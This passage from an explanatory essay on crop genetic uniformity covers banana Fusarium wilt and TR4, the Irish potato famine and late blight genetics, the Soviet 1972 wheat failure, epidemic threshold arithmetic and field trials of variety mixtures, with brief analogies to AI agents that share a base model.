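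The layout of the farms mattered too. Stover noticed that the disease spread more slowly on small Gros Michel plantations than on large ones, and he attributed this to the banana-free land between the small ones. Pegg and colleagues add that small farms may depend on rain rather than irrigation water, which can carry the fungus. Genes can't explain the difference, because all these farms grew the same clone.

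Ploetz calls the epidemics a prime example of the risks of crop monocultures and writes that dependence on Gros Michel would have been fatal to the trade if Cavendish had not been available. That seems fair, because a trade that depended on one susceptible variety had nothing else to sell until it had replanted.

### What the popular version gets wrong

In the popular version, a fungus wiped out Gros Michel in the 1950s and scientists bred Cavendish to replace it. *The Banana Apocalypse is Near*, a UMass Amherst press release, gives roughly this account and quotes the biologist Li-Jun Ma, who calls the old bananas "functionally extinct, victims of the first Fusarium outbreak in the 1950s".

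Gros Michel's decline began before the 1950s and ended in that decade. Ma's research group attributes the banana shortage in the 1920s hit song "Yes! We Have No Bananas" to the disease. If that is right, the disease was already causing shortages more than 30 years before Gros Michel stopped being the main export banana.

Cavendish was an existing variety, not one bred to replace Gros Michel. Growers in the Canary Islands had it by the 1920s, according to Stellenbosch University's *Brief history of banana Fusarium wilt*, which describes an early outbreak there. The companies that adopted Cavendish had previously had little reason to prefer it.

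The large Gros Michel plantations disappeared, but smallholders in Latin America still grow the variety for local markets. *Fusarium wilt of banana*, a guide from the agricultural research organization Alliance Bioversity International and CIAT, lists six local names for it, including Criollo and Seda. Small, scattered plots slow the disease, and a family can probably tolerate losing some plants more easily than an export plantation can.

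The world's banana crop is also much more varied than exported bananas are. Only about 16 percent of the crop is exported, according to the Alliance. *Fusarium Wilt of Banana* (Ploetz, 2015) estimates that Cavendish makes up about 45 percent of all production.

### Tropical race 4

Cavendish growers had some early warnings. The disease appeared in Cavendish plants in the Canary Islands, then in South Africa in the 1940s and Australia in the 1950s. When a few more Australian plants fell ill in 1976, observers blamed shallow, waterlogged soil. By the early 1980s many plantations in southern Queensland were seriously affected, and researchers identified a new strain, now known as subtropical race 4. It attacks Cavendish plants weakened by cold, drought or waterlogging, and it isn't known to harm Cavendish in the tropics, where most export bananas grow.

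So the industry presumed that Cavendish was highly resistant until the early 1990s, when serious outbreaks hit plantations in Sumatra and peninsular Malaysia that companies had planted to supply Japan and the Middle East. The cause, tropical race 4 (TR4), kills healthy Cavendish plants in good growing conditions. Decades of success in Latin America had shown only that Cavendish could withstand the fungi present there, a limitation shared by Hooker's 1963 corn tests.

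TR4 reached northern Australia in 1997. It was officially reported in Mozambique in 2013, on the French island of Mayotte in 2019 and in the Comoros in 2023, according to FAO's *Fortaleciendo la concienciación y la prevención de Fusarium RT4* (2025), the record of a webinar for banana growers in Ghana. It has also reached four countries in South America:

| Country | First report | Extent |
|---|---|---|
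| Colombia | 2019 | 3,927 hectares at 20 export sites as of 2025 |
| Peru | 2021 | More than 700 outbreaks on about 800 hectares by August 2025 |
| Venezuela | 2023 | Three states |
| Ecuador | 2025 | Two neighboring sites by September 2026 |

Ecuador matters most to the trade because it ships more than a quarter of all exported bananas, according to FreshPlaza's *Ecuador confirms TR4 on banana farm in El Oro*. At the FAO webinar on September 22, 2025, a speaker credited control efforts with helping to confine TR4 to three countries in the Americas. That month, Ecuador had its first suspected case, on a 7-hectare farm.

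Laboratory tests confirmed the infection in December. The government said it had contained the outbreak, according to *Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense Tropical race 4 is officially confirmed* (2026), a notice from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO). In July 2026 the authorities found a second case on the property next door, Espinoza Gutiérrez (2026) reported in *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan*. Both sites were still under monitoring in September, according to Agualongo Cruz's *A un año del Fusarium R4T, Ecuador reporta cumplimiento del 96,75%* (2026). In late November foreign specialists were in the country to train its inspectors, partly in diagnosing plants that don't yet show symptoms, the newspaper Diario Correo reported.

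The Alliance counts 26 affected countries and territories, up from 16 in 2018. The newest report is from Bangladesh, which isn't on that list and would be the 27th. EPPO's *First report of Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense Tropical race 4* (2026), published in August, describes symptoms that appeared there in early 2025 on Cavendish and local bananas in five districts. Two months earlier, EPPO carried the first report from Nepal, where sick plants were found in 2024.

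TR4 has done much more damage in Asia than in the Americas. The Alliance estimates that it has destroyed more than 200,000 hectares of bananas in South Asia and, in recent years, about 15,000 hectares in the Philippines, nearly three-quarters of which belonged to smallholders. Colombia reported no new detections in 2024 or 2025. In Peru, floods from a 2023 cyclone helped the fungus spread. Cavendish still dominates the export trade more than 30 years after the first Southeast Asian outbreaks, so "apocalypse" overstates the damage so far, although Gros Michel also dominated the trade for decades after its disease arrived.

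TR4 also threatens people who don't export bananas. According to the second part of *Panama Disease* (2005), it affects varieties that produce more than 80 percent of the world's bananas, including plantains. That figure is the share of production that is susceptible, not a forecast of losses.

### Did TR4 evolve from race 1?

Genetic evidence suggests that race 1 did not adapt to Cavendish after growers planted so much of it. This differs from the boom-and-bust pattern that breeders know from other crops, in which a pathogen adapts to a widely planted variety. *Accessory genes in tropical race 4 contributed to the recent resurgence* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the genomes of 35 strains from banana-growing regions worldwide, using about two million positions at which their DNA differed. The strains fell into three groups, one containing every race 4 strain, tropical or subtropical,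 and the other two containing the race 1 and race 2 strains. Some of the race 1 and race 2 strains were closely related to fungi that attack other plants.

*Virulence of banana wilt-causing fungal pathogen Fusarium oxysporum tropical race 4* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that tropical race 4 (TR4) has a separate evolutionary origin from race 1. Pathologists think TR4 evolved alongside bananas in the region of Indonesia and Malaysia. If so, Cavendish's resistance to race 1 never broke down. Instead, companies planted Cavendish on a large scale where a different fungus was probably already present, and people later carried that fungus to other continents.

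TR4 reproduces only asexually, so most of the current epidemic consists of one clone of the fungus spreading through one clone of the banana. The genetic basis of its virulence is less settled. Zhang and colleagues found that disabling *SIX4*, one of the "accessory" genes that only some strains carry, made the fungus less virulent. In other strains of the species, such genes often sit on separate chromosomes, but they found no such chromosomes in TR4. Dijkstra, van Westerhoven and colleagues (2025), however, in *Accessory Chromosome Contributes to Virulence of Banana Infecting Fusarium oxysporum*, attribute part of TR4's virulence to such a chromosome.

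### The search for the next banana

In 2019 Pegg and colleagues wrote that no commercially acceptable banana was resistant to TR4. Growers have some partly resistant forms of Cavendish, which came from chance mutations in laboratory-grown plantlets. The FAO webinar described countries combining tolerant varieties with beneficial microbes, crop rotation and better drainage. These measures help growers keep producing bananas despite the fungus, but they don't remove it from the soil.

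Genetic modification avoids the need to cross plants that produce hardly any seeds. In 2024 Australian regulators approved QCAV-4, a Cavendish banana to which researchers at the Queensland University of Technology had added a resistance gene from a wild banana. The university presented it as a safety net for the industry and had no immediate plans to sell it. Ecuador is leading a regional effort to improve Cavendish genetically, according to FreshPlaza's *Ecuador leads regional scientific cooperation to tackle banana phytosanitary risks*.

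These projects aim for a Cavendish that survives TR4, which makes commercial sense because exporters have built their packing lines and shipping around that fruit, as they once did around Gros Michel. But if the whole trade adopted a single modified clone, it would again depend on one source of resistance. Similarly, moving all AI agents from one base model to another could remove a known weakness, but the agents would then share any weaknesses the new model had.

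Ma studies the fungus's genes, but she considers growing a single crop the underlying problem. She suggests that shoppers try other varieties. Exporters would need many shoppers to do that, because another variety may need its own methods of harvesting, packing and shipping, as Cavendish did.

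## Did uniform potatoes cause the Irish famine?

Potato blight reached Ireland in the late summer of 1845 and ruined much of the potato harvest that year and again in 1846 and 1848. About a million people died, or one in eight, and roughly another million emigrated. The popular explanation is that the Irish all grew the same potato, the Lumper. The farm reporter Matt McIntosh calls dependence on this one variety a critical part of the story.

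Uniformity explains part of why the Irish potato crop failed, but much less of why so many people starved. The Lumper was very susceptible to blight, but so were the other potatoes that European farmers grew at the time. Belgium and the Netherlands lost most of their potatoes in 1845, yet far fewer people died there than in Ireland.

### The potato economy

Irish landlords let their land to farmers, who sublet tiny plots to laborers. The farmers grew grain, much of it for export, and the laborers grew potatoes for themselves. An acre of potatoes normally yielded six tons or more, enough to feed a laborer's family and a pig for most of the year. The family sold the pig to pay the rent. A man doing farm work ate 10 to 14 pounds of potatoes a day, usually with milk or buttermilk.

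By the 1840s about three million people, over a third of the population, ate little besides potatoes. The historians L. A. Clarkson and E. Margaret Crawford describe the diet as monotonous but nutritious in *A Non-Famine History of Ireland?* (History Ireland, 2002). The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda writes in *Ireland's Great Famine* that Ireland's potato eaters were healthier and lived longer than the poor elsewhere in Europe. But average income in Ireland was about half that in the rest of the United Kingdom, and people who already lived on the cheapest food had nothing cheaper to turn to if the crop failed. Potatoes also don't keep long enough to save from a good year for a bad one.

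The figures for these years are reconstructions because the government didn't start publishing crop returns until 1847, after two seasons of blight had changed what people planted. *The extent of the potato crop in Ireland* (Bourke, 1959) uses returns for 1844 to 1846 that were found in the Public Records Office in Dublin. *The European subsistence crisis of 1845–1850* (Vanhaute, Paping and Ó Gráda) estimates that potatoes took up about 32 percent of Ireland's arable land, compared with 14 percent in Belgium and 11 percent in the Netherlands and Prussia.

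### How common was the Lumper?

The Lumper came to Ireland from Scotland in the early 1800s. At the time, Irish farmers grew dozens of varieties, and one writer claimed in 1812 that every county had its own favorite. The Lumper spread quickly because it yielded more, tolerated poor soil and rarely failed.

Few people liked eating the Lumper. In *The Lumper Potato and the Famine*, Ó Gráda estimates from tests in the 1830s that it was 21 percent dry matter, compared with 28 percent for the popular Apple potato. The English radical William Cobbett heard in Waterford in 1834 that laborers hired to dig the better varieties were sent to another field to dig Lumpers for their own meals.

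The Lumper was a clone because farmers grew it from tubers. Popular figures for its share of the crop vary, and none seems to rest on a count of what farmers planted. Ó Gráda's evidence is indirect. A government inquiry into poverty in 1835–36 asked more than 1,500 witnesses what people ate. Nearly all mentioned potatoes, but only 21 complained that the local potatoes were bad, and some of those named the Lumper. Nine of the 21 complaints came from Galway and Mayo, in the west. In 1945–46, when folklore collectors asked about the famine, people remembered many other varieties from before it and rarely mentioned the Lumper.

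This is weak evidence, since most witnesses had no particular reason to name a variety and memories a century old can be wrong. Ó Gráda concludes that the Lumper was dominant by the 1840s, especially in the west, but that the common belief that people relied almost exclusively on it "must be qualified". Any exact percentage for the Lumper's share is probably a guess.

### How blight spreads

Late blight is caused by *Phytophthora infestans*, a water mold. It grows inside the leaf and releases proteins, called effectors, that help it get past the plant's defenses. It then produces spore cases on the leaf surface, and the wind carries them to other plants. In cool water, a spore case can release smaller spores that swim. A new generation can follow within days. A Dutch scientist who inspected fields in 1845 saw some change completely in a few days and described an unbearable stench.

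The disease also rots the tubers in the ground or in storage. Infected tubers can carry it through the winter if farmers leave them in the field, throw them on a heap or save them for planting. Farmers who plant infected tubers bring the disease into the new crop, as banana growers did when they planted infected suckers.

Blight appeared around the ports of New York and Philadelphia in 1843. In 1844 the Belgian government planted potatoes from North America on a farm in West Flanders, as part of an effort to control two older potato diseases. Some of the plants developed odd brown flecks, and some of the harvested potatoes rotted. Zadoks (2008), in *The Continental Famine*, treats this as the probable start of the European epidemic, which would mean that the imported potatoes brought the blight to Belgium.

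Observers noticed blight near Courtrai, in Belgium, in June 1845. Over the following weeks it spread through the Netherlands and parts of northern France to the English coast. In late July, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, an Irish newspaper was still praising the size of the coming potato crop. Blight reached eastern Ireland some time after the middle of August and the rest of the country after mid-September, late enough for about two-thirds of the crop to survive. The mild winter that followed probably let the pathogen survive in many places, and in 1846 blight destroyed between 75 and 90 percent of the Irish crop, depending on the estimate.

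### HERB-1

Botanists pressed and dried some of the blighted leaves, and herbaria still have them. In *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage*, Yoshida, Schuenemann and colleagues (2013) sequenced DNA from 11 of these samples, collected in Europe and North America between 1845 and 1896, and compared it with DNA from 15 modern strains. The old DNA had broken into short fragments, and only 1 to 20 percent of it came from the pathogen.

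All the old samples belonged to a single lineage, which the team named HERB-1. It differed from every modern strain they examined and had hardly changed in 50 years. The mitochondrial DNA of any two old samples differed by 0.2 bases on average, compared with 3.9 bases for modern strains of the same broad type. Scientists had earlier suspected a clone called US-1, which dominated outside Mexico and South America until the late 1970s. US-1 turned out to be a close relative of HERB-1 but not its descendant.

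Martin and a second team sequenced five other old samples the same year and argued that several lineages had reached Europe. *Mining Herbaria for Plant Pathogen Genomes* (Yoshida, Burbano and colleagues, 2014) compared genomes from both studies and found that the old samples differed from one another less than two samples of a modern clone do. Martin later co-wrote *Historic Late Blight Outbreaks Caused by a Widespread Dominant Lineage* (Saville, Martin and Ristaino, 2016), which examined 183 samples and found that one lineage, called FAM-1, caused the outbreaks on both sides of the Atlantic. FAM-1 survived in the United States for almost 100 years, so the 50 years reported in the first study were a minimum.

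The pathogen was therefore at least as uniform as the potatoes, which may eventually have hurt it. Birch and Cooke (2013), in *The early days of late blight*, point out that asexual lineages accumulate harmful mutations, which could explain why US-1 replaced HERB-1. Yoshida's team suggested instead that breeders drove HERB-1 out by adding resistance genes from a wild potato, but Birch and Cooke thought that idea needed more data.

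HERB-1 doesn't seem to have been unusually virulent. Yoshida and colleagues (2014) found that it carried forms of several effectors that modern resistance genes can detect, so it probably couldn't infect most potatoes grown today. They attribute the epidemic's severity to the extreme susceptibility of nineteenth-century varieties.

### Mexico or the Andes?

Researchers still disagree about where the pathogen first evolved. One group favors central Mexico, where the pathogen is genetically diverse, often reproduces sexually, and infects wild relatives of the potato. Another group, around Jean Ristaino at North Carolina State University, favors the Andes. Ristaino has pointed out that Mexico wasn't exporting potatoes in the 1840s, while ships carrying fertilizer from Peru could also have brought potatoes.

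The newest large study, *A pangenome analysis reveals the center of origin and evolutionary history* (Coomber, Saville and colleagues, 2025), comes from Ristaino's laboratory. It compared whole genomes from 69 samples of *P. infestans* and its six closest relatives. *P. infestans* was much closer to two species found only in the Andes than to two found in Mexico. Among the *P. infestans* samples, the famine-era ones branched off first, before modern South American and Mexican populations.

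This makes the Andes the better-supported origin for now, but it doesn't settle the matter. The study had only one sample each of two of the related species, and the team left out samples that didn't group with others from the same region when analyzing how *P. infestans* populations migrated. On either account, the pathogen came from the Americas to Europe, where potatoes had grown without it for about three centuries.

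### Would more varieties have helped?

Ó Gráda notes that all the other varieties commonly planted in Ireland also succumbed. Farmers on the Continent grew many varieties and still lost most of their crop in the worst-hit places. The weather of 1845 was only moderately favorable to infection, so Zadoks follows an earlier plant pathologist in blaming the potatoes' susceptibility.

European potatoes were not especially uniform by modern standards. Growers often raised them from true seed, which comes from sexual reproduction, to get virus-free plants. *Durable resistance to late blight (Phytophthora infestans) in old potato cultivars* reports that blight still eliminated a large part of these populations. The National Research Council groups the Irish epidemic with others in which a foreign pathogen reached a crop that had developed without it. The potatoes could vary in many ways, as American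 chestnuts did, and still lack an adequate defense.

Some people at the time did blame the way farmers propagated potatoes, but for a different reason. They thought that growing a plant from tubers year after year made it degenerate, and that this caused blight. Others tried replacing the potato with *Solanum demissum*, a wild Mexican relative reputed to resist blight. It produced a low yield of poor-quality tubers, and their plants caught blight anyway. Breeders returned to the species in the twentieth century and got resistance genes from it, but the pathogen soon overcame most of them.

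Genetic diversity did help in the long run. Part of the European potato population survived the blight of 1845 and 1846, and growers kept selecting from its descendants. Colon and colleagues tested 22 varieties introduced between 1900 and 1954 that had none of the known major resistance genes. Several had good partial resistance, which slows the growth of diseased patches on leaves, and their resistance ratings had remained stable for decades. The researchers think some of this resistance may come from the first potatoes brought to Europe.

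That did not help a family in Mayo in 1846. A wider choice of harvest dates might have saved some food, since Dutch farmers had already dug their early potatoes when blight struck in August 1845. But poor families needed potatoes that would last through the winter, which were mostly late varieties. Planting more Apples and Cups in place of Lumpers would probably not have changed the size of the harvest much. Only a strongly resistant variety would have done that, and nobody in Europe had one.

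### Uniformity and dependence

Uniformity and dependence are easy to confuse because "relying on one crop" can describe both. If all the potatoes in a country are susceptible to the same pathogen, one disease can destroy the whole crop. How much food people then lose depends on how much of their diet was potatoes. A country could grow a hundred varieties of potato and eat nothing else, or grow a single variety and live mainly on bread. Similarly, a company could run its AI agents on several base models and still be unable to work without agents.

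The blight of the 1840s allows a rough comparison because it struck countries that differed widely in how much they depended on potatoes. The consumption, yield and death figures below come from Vanhaute and colleagues, and the death figures also draw on Zadoks.

| | Potatoes eaten per person per day | Yield loss, 1845 | Yield loss, 1846 | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 2.1 kg | About 30% | About 88% | About 1 million |
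| Belgium | 0.5–0.6 kg | 87% | 43% | 40,000–50,000 |
| Netherlands | 0.7 kg | 71% | 56% | At least 53,000 |
| Prussia | 1.0–1.1 kg | No figure | 47% | 42,000 or 140,000 |

Over the two years, Belgium and the Netherlands each lost the equivalent of about 1.3 normal potato crops, and Ireland lost about 1.2. Belgium and the Netherlands also lost almost half of their rye in 1846, and rye bread was a staple there. Yet excess deaths came to about 1 percent of the population in Belgium and under 2 percent in the Netherlands, compared with about 12 percent in Ireland. In 1847 the death rate rose by about 30 percent in Belgium and the Netherlands and more than tripled in Ireland.

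All the death figures are uncertain. Ireland had no civil registration of deaths, and Ó Gráda calls the figure of a million an informed guess. Zadoks prefers about 600,000, which would still make the Irish death rate several times the Dutch one. Malaria caused some of the Dutch deaths. For Prussia, Vanhaute and colleagues give 42,000 deaths and Zadoks gives 140,000. The figure of 42,000 looks too low, because Vanhaute and colleagues also report that Prussian mortality rose by two-fifths in 1847. In a country of some 16 million people, that would mean well over 100,000 extra deaths.

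The comparison isn't perfect, because Ireland's losses came later but lasted longer, with another bad harvest in 1848. In 1847 the yield was normal, but people had planted few potatoes. Still, the size of the crop failure can't explain most of the difference in deaths, and dependence on potatoes explains much more of it.

Dependence on potatoes wasn't enough on its own to cause mass death. People in the Scottish Highlands ate nearly as many potatoes as the Irish and lost about 80 percent of the crop in 1846, but most survived. Many had emigrated before 1845, so the region was less crowded, and those who stayed could look for work in the industrial Lowlands.

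### Was there enough food?

Historians disagree about how many Irish lives better relief could have saved. The economic historian Peter Solar argues that the loss of potatoes was too large for anyone to make up. Clarkson and Crawford report that Ireland's calorie supply fell by almost a quarter over the famine, even though merchants imported American corn and exported less grain.

Others answer that blight doesn't attack grain or cattle, and that Ireland went on exporting food. The poor neither owned this food nor had the money to buy it, so in the economist Amartya Sen's terms, they lacked "entitlements" to it. Farmers had often paid laborers with land for growing potatoes instead of wages, so when the potatoes rotted, the laborers lost their pay as well as their food.

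Both arguments can be partly right. Clarkson and Crawford concede that keeping the exports at home would not have replaced all the lost potatoes, but they think it might have saved many lives. Someone, most obviously the government, would have had to buy the food for people who couldn't afford it.

The British government first relied on public works, which employed 700,000 people in the spring of 1847. The pay was too low to feed a family, and the work exposed hungry, badly clothed people to the winter. Soup kitchens then replaced the works and fed three million people a day at their peak. Deaths seem to have fallen while the kitchens were open. This is some of the best evidence that relief could work, although historians doubt how much thin gruel helped people already so weak.

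When food prices dropped that summer, the government decided the famine was now a local problem. It left most relief to the workhouses, which local taxpayers had to fund. About a quarter of all excess deaths happened there, many from contagious disease. The government also refused relief to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre and wouldn't give it up. Some officials believed God had sent the blight to cure Irish overpopulation. In all, the government spent £9.5 million on relief, which Clarkson and Crawford call a "measly amount".

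Ó Gráda is more cautious than the government's harshest critics. He thinks the usual contrast between a humane Robert Peel, prime minister until July 1846, and his dogmatic successor John Russell is too simple, because Peel faced a much milder crisis. He also stresses how extreme the disaster was. But he has no doubt that the government's stinginess raised the death rate.

Earlier and later crop failures in Ireland help separate the causes of the famine. In the winter of 1739–40, a severe frost destroyed the potatoes, and the grain harvests were poor too. Blight was not involved, yet as many as 480,000 people may have died over the next two years, possibly a larger share of the population than in the 1840s. In the early 1860s and late 1870s, blight again caused serious potato failures. Farmers had some newer varieties by then but no reliable defense against the disease until the 1890s. People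 in the west went hungry, but deaths did not rise significantly. The population was smaller, and those who remained were less poor.

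## How much does uniformity add to the risk of an epidemic?

How much uniformity adds to the risk depends mainly on whether the failure can spread from plant to plant. If it can't, as with frost, growing one variety instead of several leaves the average loss unchanged but makes a total loss far more likely. If it can, uniformity also raises the average loss, sometimes from almost nothing to nearly the whole crop. In field experiments, mixing varieties has cut disease by about half on average, though the effect in individual experiments has ranged from increasing disease to nearly eliminating it.

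### A shared weakness without spread

Suppose a wheat variety has a 1 percent chance each year of failing completely, from a cause that doesn't spread between plants. One farmer plants only that variety. Another divides the same area equally among four varieties, each with a 1 percent chance of failing. The failures are independent, so one variety's failure doesn't change the others' chances.

| | One variety | Four independent varieties |
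|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | 1% of the crop | 1% of the crop |
| Chance of some loss | 1% | 3.9% |
| Chance of losing half the crop or more | 1% | About 1 in 1,700 |
| Chance of losing everything | 1% | 1 in 100 million |

The farmer with four varieties has a bad year almost four times as often as the farmer with one, but in such a year nearly always loses only a quarter of the crop, so the average loss is the same. Losses vary less from year to year. Their standard deviation, a measure of the typical swing around the average, falls from about 10 percent of the crop to about 5 percent.

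A country with grain in storage might not care much whether it loses a quarter of its crop four times in a century or all of it once. A family that eats what it grows might care, because it could survive the smaller losses but not the total one.

The calculation assumes that the four varieties are equally reliable. If the other three each had a 3 percent chance of failing, the mixed farm would still be very unlikely to lose its whole crop, but it would lose 2.5 percent in an average year instead of 1 percent.

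It also assumes that the varieties fail independently, which matters much more. Suppose a tenth of each variety's 1 percent risk comes from a trait that all four share. The chance of losing everything is then about 1 in 1,000, which is 100,000 times higher than if the varieties failed independently. American farmers who planted several corn hybrids in 1970 were in this position, because nearly all the hybrids had T-cytoplasm. A company that ran its AI agents on several base models would likewise need to know whether those models fail independently.

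### The Soviet wheat failure of 1972

Cold, like drought, damages a crop without spreading from plant to plant. In *The Threatened Gene*, a book about the loss of crop diversity, Fowler and Mooney (1990) blame genetic uniformity for the Soviet wheat failure of 1972. In the autumn of 1971, farmers in Ukraine sowed Besostaja, a high-yielding winter wheat that did well in the milder winters of the Kuban region. January was very cold, with too little snow to insulate the plants, and then the spring rains failed. An economist following Soviet weather reports from Ottawa estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the winter wheat was lost. Fowler and Mooney write that a single variety covered forty million hectares.

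A declassified CIA list of intelligence reports, *Publications Dealing With Soviet Grain Production and Grain Imports*, confirms that the weather did great damage. According to a note from March 1972, the weather had killed about a third of the winter grain in Ukraine and Belorussia. By July, Soviet figures implied that farmers had lost 11.5 million hectares of winter grain to the cold or used them for forage, a third of the country's total. A summer drought made the harvest worse.

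The same figures show that Besostaja could not have covered 40 million hectares, because all Soviet winter grain together covered only about 35 million. Besostaja covered roughly 8 million, or about 40 percent of the winter wheat, so even if every Besostaja plant had died, other grain must have made up part of the 11.5 million hectares lost.

The case is therefore a good example of a crop failing without disease, but weak evidence about uniformity. Hardier wheat would probably have saved some of the harvest, but neither source gives losses by variety, so they don't show how much.

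### How spread changes the arithmetic

Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads by R0, the average number of new infections that one infected plant causes when all the others are susceptible. If R0 is 4, one infected plant leads to 4 more, then 16, then 64, until the disease starts running out of healthy plants.

Now suppose that only a fraction p of the plants are susceptible, the rest are completely resistant, and the two kinds are thoroughly mixed. Spores that land on resistant plants don't infect them, so each infected plant causes only p × R0 new infections. If p is below 1/R0, that number is less than 1, so each round of infections is smaller than the one before and the outbreak dies out. For R0 = 4, this happens when fewer than 25 percent of the plants are susceptible.

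Above the threshold, a formula called the final-size equation gives the damage. Let z be the share of susceptible plants that eventually become infected. Over the whole epidemic, the average plant is then exposed to p × R0 × z infectious doses. If the doses land at random, the chance that a plant receives none is e raised to the power −(p × R0 × z), where e is about 2.718. The susceptible plants that receive none are the ones that escape, so:

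1 − z = e^(−p × R0 × z)

Solving this for R0 = 4 gives the following losses:

| Susceptible share of the field (p) | New infections per infected plant at the start | Susceptible plants infected | Whole field infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 98% | 98% |
| 75% | 3 | 94% | 71% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 30% | 1.2 | 31% | 9% |
| 25% | 1 | 0% | 0% |

Some of this improvement comes from having fewer plants that can get sick. If a farmer planted equal numbers of the two kinds in separate fields, the disease would still infect 98 percent of the susceptible plants, or 49 percent of all plants. Mixing them lowers that to 40 percent. When a quarter of the plants are susceptible, about 25 percent of all plants are infected in separate fields and none in a mixture, because the resistant plants protect the susceptible ones.

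The same reasoning applies to four varieties that are each susceptible to a different race of the pathogen. A field of only one variety would lose 98 percent of its plants if the race that attacks it arrived. If the four are planted together in equal parts, only a quarter of the plants are susceptible to each race, so none of the four races can cause an epidemic. Planting four varieties did not change the average loss in the frost example, but here it removes nearly all of the loss, provided that no race can attack two of the varieties.

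Real fields differ from this model. Most spores land close to where they started, so a plant's neighbors matter more than the average plant in the field. Resistance is often partial, and the weather changes R0 from week to week. The model also starts with very few infected plants, whereas a field may receive a steady supply of spores from elsewhere, as Corn Belt fields did in 1970. A mixture that meets the threshold stops a disease from multiplying within it, but spores can still blow in and infect susceptible plants.

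### Diseases too infectious for the threshold

If R0 were 20, a farmer would have to keep the susceptible share below 5 percent to prevent an epidemic. In a half-and-half mixture of susceptible and resistant plants, nearly all the susceptible ones would still be infected in the end.

But a crop epidemic ends at harvest. Suppose a fungus has time for five generations before then, and each infection leads to 20 more per generation in a uniform field but only 10 in the half-and-half mixture. Because the mixture halves the growth in each generation, it ends up with about one thirty-second as much disease, as long as most plants are still healthy at that point. A mixture can therefore be worth planting even when its susceptible share is far above the threshold.

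Leonard, who later studied the corn blight races, worked out the general rule in 1969. As the susceptible share of a mixture shrinks, the rate at which a disease increases falls linearly with the logarithm of that share. In a review chapter in Mew, Borromeo and Hardy (2001), *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management*, the plant pathologist Christopher Mundt reports that experiments have confirmed the rule for several leaf diseases of small grains such as wheat and barley.

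Slower growth may matter more over a large area. Turbulent air lifts some spores above the crop and carries them far from their source. A model of this process, applied to data from six rust epidemics, predicted that the edge of an epidemic would speed up as it advanced, rather than move at the constant speed expected if the number of spores fell by the same fraction with every meter. Mundt argues that, with this acceleration, the gap between a mixture and a uniform crop would widen with distance, and that small experimental plots would miss much of the benefit of mixtures.

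### Corn blends and barley mixtures

*Influence of Tillage, Planting Date, Inoculum Survival, and Mixed Populations on Epidemiology* describes plots in Georgia that Sumner and Littrell planted with blends of normal corn and corn with T-cytoplasm, the trait that the corn blight fungus exploited. Yield losses were directly proportional to the percentage of T-cytoplasm plants. Losses also depended on how far plants were from the T-cytoplasm corn that the researchers had deliberately infected.

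A proportional loss means that a half-and-half blend lost about half as much as pure T-cytoplasm corn. The normal plants replaced some of the susceptible ones but didn't noticeably protect the rest. The model predicts this for a very infectious disease that has time to run its course. The trial's design may also have contributed, because a source of infection inside a small trial supplies spores whose spread the mixture would otherwise have slowed. The result suggests that for farmers who could get only blended seed in 1971, the blend reduced their risk by roughly the share of normal seed in it.

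East German farmers grew no mixtures of barley varieties in 1980, but by 1990 they grew them on 92 percent of their barley land, about 300,000 hectares. Over the same decade, the severity of powdery mildew, a fungal disease of the leaves, fell from 50 percent to 10 percent. No comparison region kept growing single varieties, so other changes could have contributed. Still, the size of the decline fits Mundt's view that mixtures work better on commercial farms than in small plots. In small trials, spores drift from heavily diseased single-variety plots into neighboring mixtures, which makes the mixtures look less effective than they are.

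### Rice in Yunnan

The best-known trial took place in Yunnan, a province in southwestern China whose cool, wet climate favors rice blast, a fungal disease. Farmers there grew hybrid rice that was fairly resistant to blast and glutinous (sticky) rice, which was very susceptible but highly valued.

The project's first experiment, in 1997, failed. Researchers planted different varieties in neighboring fields of about 0.07 hectares each, but the susceptible fields still became badly diseased. Nearby farmers in a similar experiment changed the design by planting one row of glutinous rice after every four rows of hybrid rice, as some local farmers had done since about 1983, and blast fell sharply.

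The researchers adopted the farmers' design. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2000) reports the results from all the rice fields in five townships in 1998 (812 hectares) and ten in 1999 (3,342 hectares). The team set up 15 survey sites in 1998 and 30 in 1999. At each site, they divided a field into three plots, one with the mixture, one with only the glutinous variety and one with only the hybrid. They measured the share of grain-head branches that the fungus had killed.

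Glutinous rice had 94 percent less severe blast in the mixtures than when grown alone, and it yielded 89 percent more. The hybrid rice had little blast to begin with, but in 1999 it had 59 percent less in the mixtures. Because the farmers added the glutinous rows without thinning the hybrid, the mixed fields also produced over 800 kilograms more rice per hectare in total. By the second year, farmers in the area didn't need to spray fungicide on the leaves to control blast. In 2000 the method spread to 42,500 hectares.

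Only one row in five was glutinous, so the susceptible share was about 20 percent, which would be below the threshold for a disease with an R0 of 4. The trial didn't measure R0, so the match may be a coincidence. But the contrast with the failed experiment fits the theory, because spores from a glutinous plant in its own small field land mostly on other glutinous plants, whatever the neighbors are growing.

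Other mechanisms may have helped. The glutinous rice was taller than the hybrid, and the different spacing may have changed the humidity around it. Exposure to a race that a plant can resist may trigger its defenses against other races (induced resistance). The project's researchers were still running experiments to separate these explanations when they described the trial in the volume edited by Mew and colleagues. The 94 percent is therefore the effect of the whole planting system, and the genes of the neighboring plants account for an unknown part of it.

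The mixture also suited local conditions unusually well. Farmers in Yunnan harvest by hand, so they could keep the two kinds of rice separate. Growers who harvest by machine need varieties that ripen together, reach about the same height and are similar enough in quality to sell as one product. Some growers find varieties that meet these requirements, and Mundt notes that even malt producers, who are demanding buyers, have accepted mixed barley.

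### The average across many trials

Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined the results of 102 studies of crops, animals and other hosts. The crop data came from 235 experiments in 55 studies, more than half of them on wheat. Disease in mixtures averaged 49 percent of the level in single-variety plantings. Averaging by study, so that studies with many experiments didn't dominate, gave 58 percent. Mixtures therefore reduced disease by roughly 40 to 50 percent, a large effect but much smaller than the one in Yunnan.

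Uneven mixtures worked better than even ones, possibly because many of them, like Yunnan's, consist mostly of resistant plants. Adding resistant plants lowers the amount of disease in a field even if they don't protect their neighbors, as in the Georgia corn plots, so the average halving of disease doesn't measure protection alone.

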